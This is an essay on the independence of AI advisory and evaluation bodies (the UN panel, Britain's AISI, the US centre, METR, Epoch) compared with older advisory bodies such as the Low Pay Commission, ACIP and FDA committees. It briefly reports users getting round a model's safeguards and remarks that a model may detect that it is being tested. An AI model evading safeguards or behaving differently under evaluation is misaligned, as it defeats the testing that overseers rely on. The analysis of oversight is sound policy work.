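The panel has no models to test, so it relies on other people's evidence. In its preliminary report, it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet Tucker and colleagues found that the report's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on developers' benchmark scores and on evidence from groups close to the developers. They object that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

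A panel that reviews existing research can't avoid using developers' evidence, because nobody else has much evidence about the newest models. But it could state beside each claim who ran the test and whether anyone else has repeated it. A legislator could then give less weight to a company's favorable claims about its own product than to a result that AISI had confirmed.

The panel also has a mandate to set out where scientists disagree. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report instead offers a "smoothed broad consensus" and notes only that no member endorses every point. Forty experts from different disciplines and regions must have had real disputes. If the report had named the dissenters, readers could have checked whether the four company employees repeatedly took the same side. Ireland's short dissent from the interim safety report in 2024 shows that recording a disagreement needn't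 take much space.

Critics see different influences in the panel's choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research of some prominent members. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, sees the influence of the UN, which has for years promoted the spread of AI as a route to economic development. The report recommends wider use of AI while warning that a few firms in a few countries control it. Either emphasis might be justified, but readers can't tell without an account of how the panel chose and ranked its topics. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, so the panel has time to write that account.

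### Should governments approve the text?

The UN says in its FAQ that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. But the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote, coordinates that secretariat. According to Oweke, the member states hadn't wanted to give that office the job.

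Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that a panel can also be too far from governments, which may ignore work they had no part in. They are more willing to accept findings from an institution that answers their questions and understands their circumstances. But scientists need the freedom to report things that governments would rather not hear, and the findings lose credibility if governments interfere too much.

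His examples of a workable balance are the IPCC and its equivalent for biodiversity. In both, an assembly of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The UN's AI panel has no such assembly. Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write and administer them, including the rules on conflicts of interest that the chairs and vice-chairs may themselves have.

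Before joining the think tank, Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. His background explains his interest in the question, but it doesn't weaken his point about rules, because a body that writes its own conflict-of-interest policy invites suspicion even if the policy is good.

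His case is less convincing for the IPCC's rule that governments approve the summary line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call the body's most serious independence problem. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a report on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that they had also deleted about three-quarters of the text on his subject. The material stayed in the full report, which few politicians read.

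Line-by-line government approval would probably work worse for AI than it does for the IPCC. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, and either could strike out a sentence that embarrassed its own companies. A frontier model would also be out of date long before an IPCC-length cycle ended. Approval may tie a government to a finding, but it gives legislators no extra reason to believe the finding.

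The *International AI Safety Report* uses a milder arrangement, in which government nominees can't overrule the chair but agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The UN panel could copy this and let governments submit questions in public. This would give them some stake in the answers without letting them delete any.

### Britain's institute and its access to models

Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers were able to remove bias and freedom of speech from its agenda in 2025. Such a decision can affect what the public hears about AI even if nobody falsifies a result.

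The institute's senior staff have also worked closely with the politicians they advise. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. Establishing the zones is economic promotion, and someone trying to attract AI investment to Britain has a reason to prefer good news about the technology.

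The advantage is that the government has heard the institute's concerns from someone it trusts. Leung has also given up her two full-time roles, so the overlap may be smaller now. It would still be sensible for the institute to say whether she takes part in decisions about publishing its findings.

Suspicion about outside influence predates the institute. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) accused the institute's forerunner of being open to private interests. The investigation mainly used members' backgrounds to infer what they might decide, which is weak evidence unless someone can point to a decision that supports the inference.

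The dependence on access is much easier to document. Events in 2026 showed that the American government, as well as the developers, could interrupt AISI's access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide until the department lifted the order on 30 June, as Rudaw reported.

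In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Its two sources were anonymous, one of them a senior administration official. A letter from AISI that month gives the report some support. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. However, Anthropic could have had its own reasons for restricting access.

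Narayan confirmed AISI's access in October. The Indian Express noted that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list all the models. Google wasn't one of the two companies in Politico's report, so his one example doesn't show that the institute had received the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Asked about access more generally, he was confident that the institute "will be able to test" the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

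This kind of dependence could affect AISI's advice even if no company complains about a report. The minister who negotiates with Washington for access also oversees AISI, which tests the models. If AISI found something embarrassing about an American product during those talks, he would have a reason to want the report delayed. No evidence has emerged that this happened in October, but a delay of a few weeks would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

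### The American centre

The US government has substantially changed an advisory body without abolishing it. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department said the centre would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would look for national security risks, such as AI help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and for weaknesses in foreign models. It would also oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American technology.

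The centre has to defend American products abroad, so it is badly placed to judge them. In September 2025 it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but it favours the products the centre has to defend, so a foreign government would want another team to repeat the tests.

Since then the centre, now called CAISSI, has moved closer to the White House. Its directors in 2026 served only briefly, and their successors will have learned from this how little protection they have. The centre probably depends less on the companies' goodwill than AISI does, because its parent department can block exports of a model, as Anthropic learned in June. A company that could lose its foreign customers has a strong reason to let the department's testers examine its models. The government's power therefore gives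 the centre some independence from the companies, though the centre has very little independence from the government itself.

Because the centre doesn't publish its results, a missing report also reveals less than it would from a body that withholds only some reports. In the example of the 200 models, a missing report raised the probability of a serious problem from 30% to 70%. If the institute had published nothing about any model, the probability would have stayed at 30% for each one. If Politico's account is right, the White House also wanted this centre to test new models before foreigners could. If the companies had agreed to that permanently, a body that doesn't publish its results would always have run the first official test of an American model.

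### Private evaluators

METR gets most of its money from donors, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though donors may also have views on AI. Other evaluators take developers' money. The best-known dispute about this concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research non-profit, built with funding from OpenAI. Because its agreement had restricted what it could reveal, Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed not to train on them.

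Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. The score may have been obtained honestly, but people outside the two organisations had no good way to confirm that. A safety evaluation under similar terms would be of little use to a legislator, even if the evaluator did everything properly.

Evaluators may also have to accept confidentiality to get better access. In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports weren't subject to this condition. Readers got a better-informed evaluation than an outsider could have produced, but they have to trust that OpenAI asked only for the removal of real secrets.

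The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

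The economists made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also simpler than repeating an AI test, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. But the result suggests that auditors paid by the companies they inspect can be badly misleading, and that a government can improve auditing without replacing the auditors. California's new audit laws restrict conflicts of interest but let developers choose their own auditors.

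Even with a central fund, evaluators would still need developers' consent. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can refuse it access to a model without giving a reason.

### How much closeness is necessary

People who defend these arrangements say that good advice requires close contact with companies and governments. Many of those who can test a frontier model learned how at or near an AI company, and the companies hold much of the evidence. A panel that excluded everyone with ties to the companies might be independent but know very little. Ministers might not read reports from a body that had no contact with them.

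Close ties to AI companies do help an advisory body recruit experts and get information, but they are less necessary than their supporters sometimes suggest. The EU bars members of its expert panel from working for an AI provider and still filled 60 places. The panel's experts can also get company documents through the AI Office's legal powers, so they don't depend entirely on a developer's goodwill. Close ties matter most where a body has no legal right to company information.

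An advisory body can also use industry's knowledge without giving company employees a vote on everything. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have had a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The UN instead made company employees full members. Under the Oxford plan, Barral could have explained to a working group how Google DeepMind tests its models, while others decided the panel's conclusions.

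A body's need for expertise also doesn't justify hiding its members' interests or letting a developer approve its conclusions. The table lists the safeguards that would most reduce each kind of dependence.

| Dependence | Useful safeguards | What they can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pooled funding for several years, with amounts and conditions published | Cuts when the funding comes up for renewal |
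| Appointments | An open call, fixed terms, dismissal only for misconduct, public declarations of interests | A choice of experts who all think alike |
| Access | A legal right to test models before release | A foreign government's ban on sharing them |
| Publication | A right to publish without approval, a deadline, and a public list of models tested | Excessive secrecy in the name of security or trade secrets |

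Several of these include disclosure because it is easy to introduce, but disclosure only lets people see an influence. Even if the UN panel published every donation, its donors could still withdraw their funding. Tucker and colleagues therefore also ask for pooled funding and a firm separation between the panel and its secretariat. Fixed terms help too, but less as they near their end, when a member who wanted another term would have a reason to stay on good terms with governments. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

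Britain could give AISI a right of access by requiring developers to let it test frontier models before selling them in the country. But a developer might stop selling there, and the law couldn't compel the US government to let a model leave the United States. An agreement with the US government would help more with the second problem, though the events of 2026 suggest that it could be short-lived.

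The public list of tested models would take the least effort. AISI could publish the name of each model when testing starts, along with the date it expects to report. Members of Parliament would then know which reports were overdue and could ask the minister why.

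## How older advisory bodies kept or lost deference

A member of Parliament may be able to shame a minister into publishing an overdue report, but the minister can still ignore its advice. Five older advisory bodies have records long enough to compare how governments treated their advice. The three British bodies are the Low Pay Commission, the Climate Change Committee and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The two American ones are the committees of outside experts that advise the FDA on medicines, and the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

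How often a government follows advice is only a rough measure of deference, because ministers may have wanted to do the same thing anyway, and they usually choose the questions. Cases where ministers disagreed with their advisers are more revealing, both for what the ministers did and for what happened to the advisers afterwards.

### The Low Pay Commission

Britain had no national minimum wage until April 1999. Business groups and the Conservative Party expected one to destroy jobs, and some trade unions thought it would weaken collective bargaining. Labour's 1992 manifesto proposed a minimum of half of median male earnings. Rutter writes in *Putting low pay out of commission* that this became "an electoral albatross". Before the 1997 election the party dropped the formula and promised an independent commission to advise on the figure.

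The business secretary appoints the Low Pay Commission's nine members, according to the government manual page *Roles and responsibilities*. Three have a background in business, three in trade unions, and three are independent, mostly labour economists. The members had a strong reason to agree, because a split would have returned the decision to politicians. All their recommendations up to 2019 were unanimous, according to the commission's *20 years of the National Minimum Wage* (2019).

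Agreement among the commissioners suited ministers too. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible at the start, told a later seminar that she had to persuade her colleagues to adopt the first report "entirely un-amended", so that none of them would need to get involved in the detail. She only partly succeeded. The commission had recommended the full adult rate from the age of 21 and £3.20 an hour for workers aged 18 to 20, but the government started the adult rate at 22 and set the younger workers' rate at £3.00.

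A minister who departs from the commission's advice must give both Houses of Parliament a written statement of reasons. The *National Minimum Wage Act 1998* extends this duty to questions that ministers refer to the commission later. Ministers have rejected its advice mainly on the rates for young people and apprentices. In 2008 the government accepted the commission's figures but again refused to lower the age for the adult rate (Eurofound, *Government accepts recommendations for increase in national minimum wage*, 2008). It lowered the age in October 2010, twelve years after the commission first recommended doing so.

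By contrast, when ministers rejected the commission's advice on apprentices, they set higher rates than it recommended. *Government approves new National Minimum Wage rate of £6.31* (2013) reports that the commission advised freezing the apprentice rate in 2013 because many employers weren't complying with it, but ministers raised it. In 2015 the commission recommended an increase from £2.73 to £2.80. The government chose £3.30, a 21% rise, and accepted all the other recommended rates, according to BIS's *Government report on Apprentice Rate for October 2015* (2015). A general election was a few weeks away, which may have influenced the decision.

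The effects of the minimum wage became visible quickly. In early 2000, less than a year after it began, the Conservatives dropped their promise to abolish it, saying it had caused "less damage to employment than we feared", as quoted in Personnel Today. By 2019 the commission had paid for more than 30 studies of the effects on jobs and hours and had found no strong evidence of harm. The commission has an interest in that conclusion, but *The minimum wage is the single most successful economic policy*, published by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, also gives the commission much of the credit for turning a bitter argument into cross-party agreement.

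Officials reached a similar view in BIS's *Triennial Review of the Low Pay Commission (LPC)* (2013), after asking employers, unions and others whether the government still needed the commission. Employers and unions both wanted to keep it, although they often disagree about pay. However, only about half of those asked replied, and BIS also sponsored the commission. The commission had eight staff and a budget of £827,000 that year, so a body doesn't need to be large to be influential.

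The commission's worst moment came in July 2015, when George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, announced a higher "National Living Wage" for workers aged 25 and over, starting at £7.20 and reaching 60% of median earnings by 2020. He hadn't consulted the commission first, so he didn't have to explain rejecting a recommendation. Rutter feared that he had fatally damaged the arrangement, since a commission given both the starting rate and the final target has little left to recommend.

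That fear now looks exaggerated. Ministers accepted the commission's advice in 2024 and again, in full, in 2025, according to the Low Pay Commission and its *Minimum wage rates for 2026*. But the commission's question has narrowed to how fast to approach a target that governments choose. When ministers asked what would justify a target above two-thirds of median earnings, the commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) said the choice was political and depended on how much risk of job losses the government would accept.

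On 28 October 2026 the government again accepted all the commission's recommendations, including a main rate of £13.21 from April 2027. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026) reports that the commission also advised the government to pause raising the rate for 18-to-20-year-olds to the adult level, which delays a Labour manifesto promise. The commission had found little evidence that earlier rises had reduced youth employment, but thought further large rises might.

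Arab News' *UK's Healey says minimum wage to rise by 3.9 percent* reports that ministers had changed the commission's instructions in March to give it more scope to consider the job market for young workers. They may therefore have wanted permission to delay their promise, even though they appear to have given it up because their advisers told them to.

### The Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008, with only a handful of votes against. The British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint it jointly. It recommends "carbon budgets", which limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years, and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government must reply to each report, and must publish its reasons if it sets a budget at a different level than the committee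 advised.

Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended and accepted its 2019 advice to aim for net zero emissions by 2050, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emitted. Ministers have been much slower to adopt the policies that would meet these limits. Policies such as telling people to replace their boilers are harder for ministers to accept than targets that fall due after they leave office. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts needed for the country's 2030 target.

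The committee's work has also helped members of Parliament challenge ministers. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied parliamentary debates from the committee's first decade and found that politicians treated it as a trusted source of information and used its work to press for stronger policies. This is some evidence of deference in belief, but weaker evidence that the committee changed anyone's mind, because politicians who already want stronger policies will naturally quote experts who agree with them.

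The agreement between the UK's main parties on the Climate Change Act ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Her party had supported the Act in 2008, and a former Conservative minister, Lord Deben, had chaired the Climate Change Committee for over a decade. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who put the net zero target into law, called the promise a catastrophic mistake.

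The party objected partly over energy bills and partly over who decides policy. Judges had found the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. In opponents' view, expert advice is no longer just advice once ministers adopt it as a target and judges enforce it. They have a point, although Parliament gave the budgets their legal force and can remove it.

### The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs

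The home secretary appoints the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises on how dangerous illegal drugs are and how strictly the law should treat them. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into three classes, from Class A, which carries the heaviest penalties, to Class C, which carries the lightest. Ministers must consult the council before they change a drug's class, but they don't have to follow its advice.

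In 2004 the British government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C, as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had advised. In 2008 the council advised leaving it there, but ministers moved it back to Class B. In 2009 they also rejected the council's advice to take ecstasy out of Class A.

In a lecture published in October 2009, the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, criticised the decision on cannabis and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis and ecstasy. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him, saying that Nutt couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's defenders replied that he had described evidence in an academic lecture, as scientists are supposed to do. Five other members of the council resigned within a fortnight.

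Johnson's argument has some force when an adviser attacks a decision that depended on values as well as evidence. Ministers might reasonably keep a drug in a higher class to send a message, even if it is less harmful than alcohol. But a chair who is not allowed to say publicly that one drug is more harmful than another can't tell voters whether a minister has understood the facts. Under principles the government published in 2010, scientific advisers keep their academic freedom and ministers should explain decisions that go against scientific advice.

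The new principles didn't make ministers any more willing to accept unwelcome advice. In 2014 the government banned khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, against the council's advice. In 2023 it made possession of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, a crime under the 1971 Act, although the council had advised against this earlier that year. In both cases ministers gave reasons that went beyond the drug's effects on health, such as antisocial behaviour.

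British ministers have readily followed the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs when it recommends banning a new drug, as they did with mephedrone in 2010. They are much more likely to refuse when it recommends leniency. The council therefore has the most influence when its advice is likely to be popular, a pattern that a single acceptance rate for its recommendations would hide.

### The FDA's advisory committees

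The FDA appoints outside doctors, scientists and statisticians to committees that discuss medicines in public and usually vote on them. The agency decides which medicines the committees review and doesn't have to follow their votes. Unlike the British bodies, these committees advise a regulator with its own experts.

The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory committees. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the agency disagreed with 22% of their recommendations from 2008 to 2015. C. Joseph Ross Daval, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found that its actions matched 88% of the committees' votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021. For new drugs, the FDA granted approval after 97% of favourable votes and withheld it after 67% of unfavourable ones.

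These figures sound like strong deference, but an agency that ignored its advisers would often agree with them by accident. Suppose 70% of votes on new drugs are favourable, which is close to the real proportion. With the rates above, the FDA approves about 78% of the drugs and agrees with the committees 88% of the time. If it approved the same share of drugs without looking at the votes, the two would still agree in this share of cases:

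(0.70 × 0.78) + (0.30 × 0.22) ≈ 0.61

The agency's decisions matched the committee's votes 88% of the time, 27 points above the 61% that would be no evidence of deference. That gap doesn't prove that the votes changed decisions, because the committee and the agency's staff had read the same trial results.

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested that it had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the trial with the better result could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

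The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The agency hadn't asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned, including Kesselheim, who called it probably the worst drug approval in recent American history.

Regulators overruled the committee, but its view of the drug later prevailed. In 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Few doctors prescribed it, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

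An agency can also avoid disagreement by asking for less advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, but in September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said the agency wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs. If the FDA asked for advice only when it expected to agree, its rate of agreement would rise even as the committees became less important.

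### The vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The health secretary appoints its members, including up to 19 who can vote (Mahatole, *Health Secretary Kennedy appoints 2 new members to CDC's vaccine advisory panel*). The CDC's director may reject a recommendation, but for decades directors seldom did. One exception came in September 2021, when Director Rochelle Walensky recommended Covid-19 boosters for people in high-risk jobs after the committee had voted against it.

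Insurers and some states use the committee's recommendations to decide which vaccines to cover, as Tirrell and Christensen explain in *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week* (2026). Since 1993 the committee has also had authority to decide, not just recommend, which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme covers, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

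In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" and said that removing them would restore public trust. But the committee was by then more independent of industry than it had been for decades. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

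Many of the members Kennedy chose had expressed anti-vaccine views. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from about 17 to 11, according to Fox News' *RFK Jr reshapes CDC vaccine panel with new OB-GYN appointments* (2026). Medical societies had sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the new schedule and the new appointments. HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026) reports that the judge called the group "distinctly unqualified".

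Kennedy then changed the committee's rules. The April charter directed it to look for gaps in research on vaccine safety and gave non-voting seats to groups sceptical of vaccines, as Goodman reports in *RFK Jr.’s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee* (2026). The health department called the renewal routine. A lawyer who had worked for Kennedy's presidential campaign welcomed the prospect of a committee that would consider safety as well as effectiveness, though the old committee had already considered both. Another charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.

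By the autumn the court order was preventing the committee from meeting, and the department was accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. Vaccine policymaking has continued without the committee. In August President Trump signed an executive order calling for children to receive their vaccines at separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

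Others have tried to take the committee's place. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, and California, Oregon and Washington formed an alliance to issue joint advice. The main association of American health insurers promised that its members would continue until the end of 2026 to cover every vaccine the committee had recommended as of 1 September 2025. But Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' guidance "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee. They also can't add a vaccine to the federal programme for children. Walensky said that, during a measles outbreak, nobody was settling questions such as whether to give an extra early dose of the vaccine.

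Polls suggest that the removals didn't restore public trust. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of adults who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in the autumn of 2025. Some of the fall came before the new members had done much, so their actions can't be the whole cause. KFF also asked about the CDC, not the committee, which most people have probably never heard of.

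### Three explanations

The table sets out the differences that might explain why some of these bodies kept deference and others lost it.

| Body | Who appoints it | Must the government respond? | How visible are its results? | How often has the government followed it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Pay Commission | Business secretary | Yes, with reasons for any departure | High: yearly figures on pay and jobs | Nearly always on the main rate, less often on youth and apprentice rates | The chancellor set his own target in 2015, and the commission now works towards such targets |
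| Climate Change Committee | British and devolved governments | Yes, to yearly reports and with reasons for a different carbon budget | Emissions are visible, but the committee's effect on them is not | On all of the first six carbon budgets, much less on policies | The Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the Act |
| Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Home secretary | Must consult it, and since 2010 should explain refusals | Low | Usually on stricter control, often not on leniency | The home secretary dismissed its chair in 2009 |
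| FDA advisory committees | FDA | No | Mixed: some drugs show clear effects and others don't | 78% or 88%, depending on the study | The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 and holds fewer meetings |
| ACIP | Health secretary | No | High in statistics, low for a single family | Almost always until 2025 | The health secretary removed all its members in 2025 |

Visible results helped the Low Pay Commission. Its opponents had predicted that a minimum wage would destroy jobs, and within a year they could see that it hadn't. By contrast, nobody can tell whether the drugs council's advice reduced drug deaths, because those depend on so many other things.

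ACIP is a counterexample to this explanation. CDC researchers estimated in 2024 that routine vaccination had prevented more than 1.1 million deaths among American children born between 1994 and 2023. But parents can't tell when a vaccine has kept their child from catching measles, whereas low-paid workers notice a higher wage. Good results may protect an adviser only when the people whose support matters can notice them without reading a study. The benefits of a successful warning about AI would also be hard to notice, because the harm would not have happened.

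The two bodies whose advice the government must by law respond to have fared better than the drugs council and ACIP, which suggests that the duty helps. When British ministers rejected a recommended rate for apprentices, they had to say so and defend the decision in Parliament. But the FDA has no such duty and still follows most of its committees' votes, and ACIP kept deference for sixty years without one.

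A duty to respond also applies only to the question that the advisers answered. Osborne avoided it by announcing a new wage before asking the commission about it. The FDA could easily have met such a duty when it approved aducanumab, because it had switched to an argument that the committee hadn't voted on. The duty doesn't protect the advisers' positions either. One of the three seats for workers on the Low Pay Commission stood empty from early 2023 until at least October 2024, although the commission had asked the government to fill it. A duty on ministers to answer AISI's reports would be less useful if ministers could also choose the topics.

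The loss of cross-party support best matches the timing of the crises. The UK's Climate Change Committee was fairly safe while both main parties backed the Climate Change Act, and its future became uncertain when one of them stopped. American trust in vaccine advice had also split along party lines during the Covid-19 pandemic, before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary.

Agreement between the parties can hurt an adviser, as it did the drugs council. Labour ministers overruled the council on cannabis and ecstasy, and Conservative ministers overruled it on khat and nitrous oxide. Neither party expected to gain votes by being lenient. The aducanumab dispute doesn't fit a partisan explanation either, because it was mainly between the FDA and its scientific advisers.

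Cross-party support may also be as much a result of deference as a cause. The Low Pay Commission started without it and gained it after the minimum wage had worked. Norris's *Twenty-five years on* credits the commission's membership, which included its likely opponents. An employers' group that attacked a recommendation would have been attacking something three people from business had signed. The other four bodies consist mainly of experts, so they have no equivalent protection.

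A similar commission on AI would include people from AI companies and people who bear the risks, such as hospital managers or workers, and would need them to agree. It would rely on balancing declared interests, whereas the safeguards for expert panels try to keep interests out. This could work for a question like how long to test a model before release, where the sides can compromise. It would work badly for a factual question, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network, which bargaining can't settle.

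Five cases can suggest causes but can't establish them. Three explanations, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so some combinations don't appear here. The five bodies are also well known partly because politicians fought over them. Many others may have kept or lost deference without attracting notice, and they might show a different pattern.

### Losing the government or losing the public

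An advisory body can lose influence over the government while keeping the public's trust, or the reverse. Ministers didn't follow the drugs council's advice on cannabis in 2008, but nothing suggests that voters had stopped believing its scientists. Ministers usually didn't dispute the council's facts but said they had other things to consider, so they were declining to act on its advice more than doubting it.

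The new ACIP, by contrast, had the health secretary's support, but medical societies, several states and the insurers preferred other advice. Kennedy had replaced the members, but he couldn't make doctors trust the new ones. People had apparently trusted the old committee because of its members and methods, so the name alone wasn't enough to keep their trust.

Public trust in an adviser can also divide by party. Trust in the CDC fell mainly among Democrats in the months after Kennedy removed ACIP's members, whereas Republicans' trust was already low. A national average can hide such a change. An AI institute that became one party's adviser could keep the trust of half the country, then lose its influence at the next election.

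Losing the government's deference damages an advisory body most when nobody else can act on its advice. The drugs council had no other way to change the law. The FDA's committee did better over aducanumab because Medicare and doctors had seen its public vote and the evidence behind it, and could make their own decisions about the drug. If British ministers stopped listening to AISI, hospitals, insurers and other governments could still use its published tests. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so they could not use its work in the same way if its own government stopped listening.

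## How legislators and the public have responded to advice on AI

Governments have had expert advice on frontier AI only since about 2023, so no AI adviser has a record as long as the Low Pay Commission's. But pollsters have asked people whom they trust on AI, and California, Britain, the United States and the European Union have all received warnings or recommendations.

### Whom people trust

Many Americans distrust both the government and companies on AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The experts were almost as sceptical, at 53% and 55%.

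Americans seem to trust independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle guardrails for AI, according to a survey cited in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). Rose gives no figures, so the preference could be strong or slight. He adds that Democrats and independents had much less trust in the federal government, probably because Republicans control it. Someone who favors independent experts might therefore still distrust CAISSI, which is part of a government department.

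In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. AISI has no such power. The British public apparently wants a regulator, but the survey doesn't show whose advice people would want it to follow.

None of these answers shows that people defer to experts. Respondents can tell a pollster they trust experts without having to follow any advice, and "independent experts" is vague enough that they can all imagine experts who share their opinions. The preference is also relative, so a person who trusts experts a little and companies not at all will rank experts first but may still ignore their advice.

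Agreement between experts and the public doesn't prove deference. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, but people could easily have reached that view without hearing from any experts. The two groups disagreed about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected to be positive. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so many of them presumably work in AI, and a layperson who checked their interests might discount their optimism. But most of the public had probably never heard what these experts thought.

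An experiment can separate deference from agreement. Researchers could ask two randomly chosen groups about the same AI bill and tell only one group that a safety institute supports it. If support was 79% in that group and 75% in the other, the endorsement would have persuaded about four people in every hundred, and another 75 would have supported the bill without it.

In 2021, economists told a random group of people in the Czech Republic that about 90% of Czech doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. The public thought only about half did. Learning the true figure raised the group's vaccination rate by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months. This is good evidence that expert opinion can change what people do, but the effect was small, and most people know a doctor, while almost no one knows an AI tester. AI testers also disagree about the largest risks, so an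 advisory body often couldn't truthfully say that 90% of experts agreed with it.

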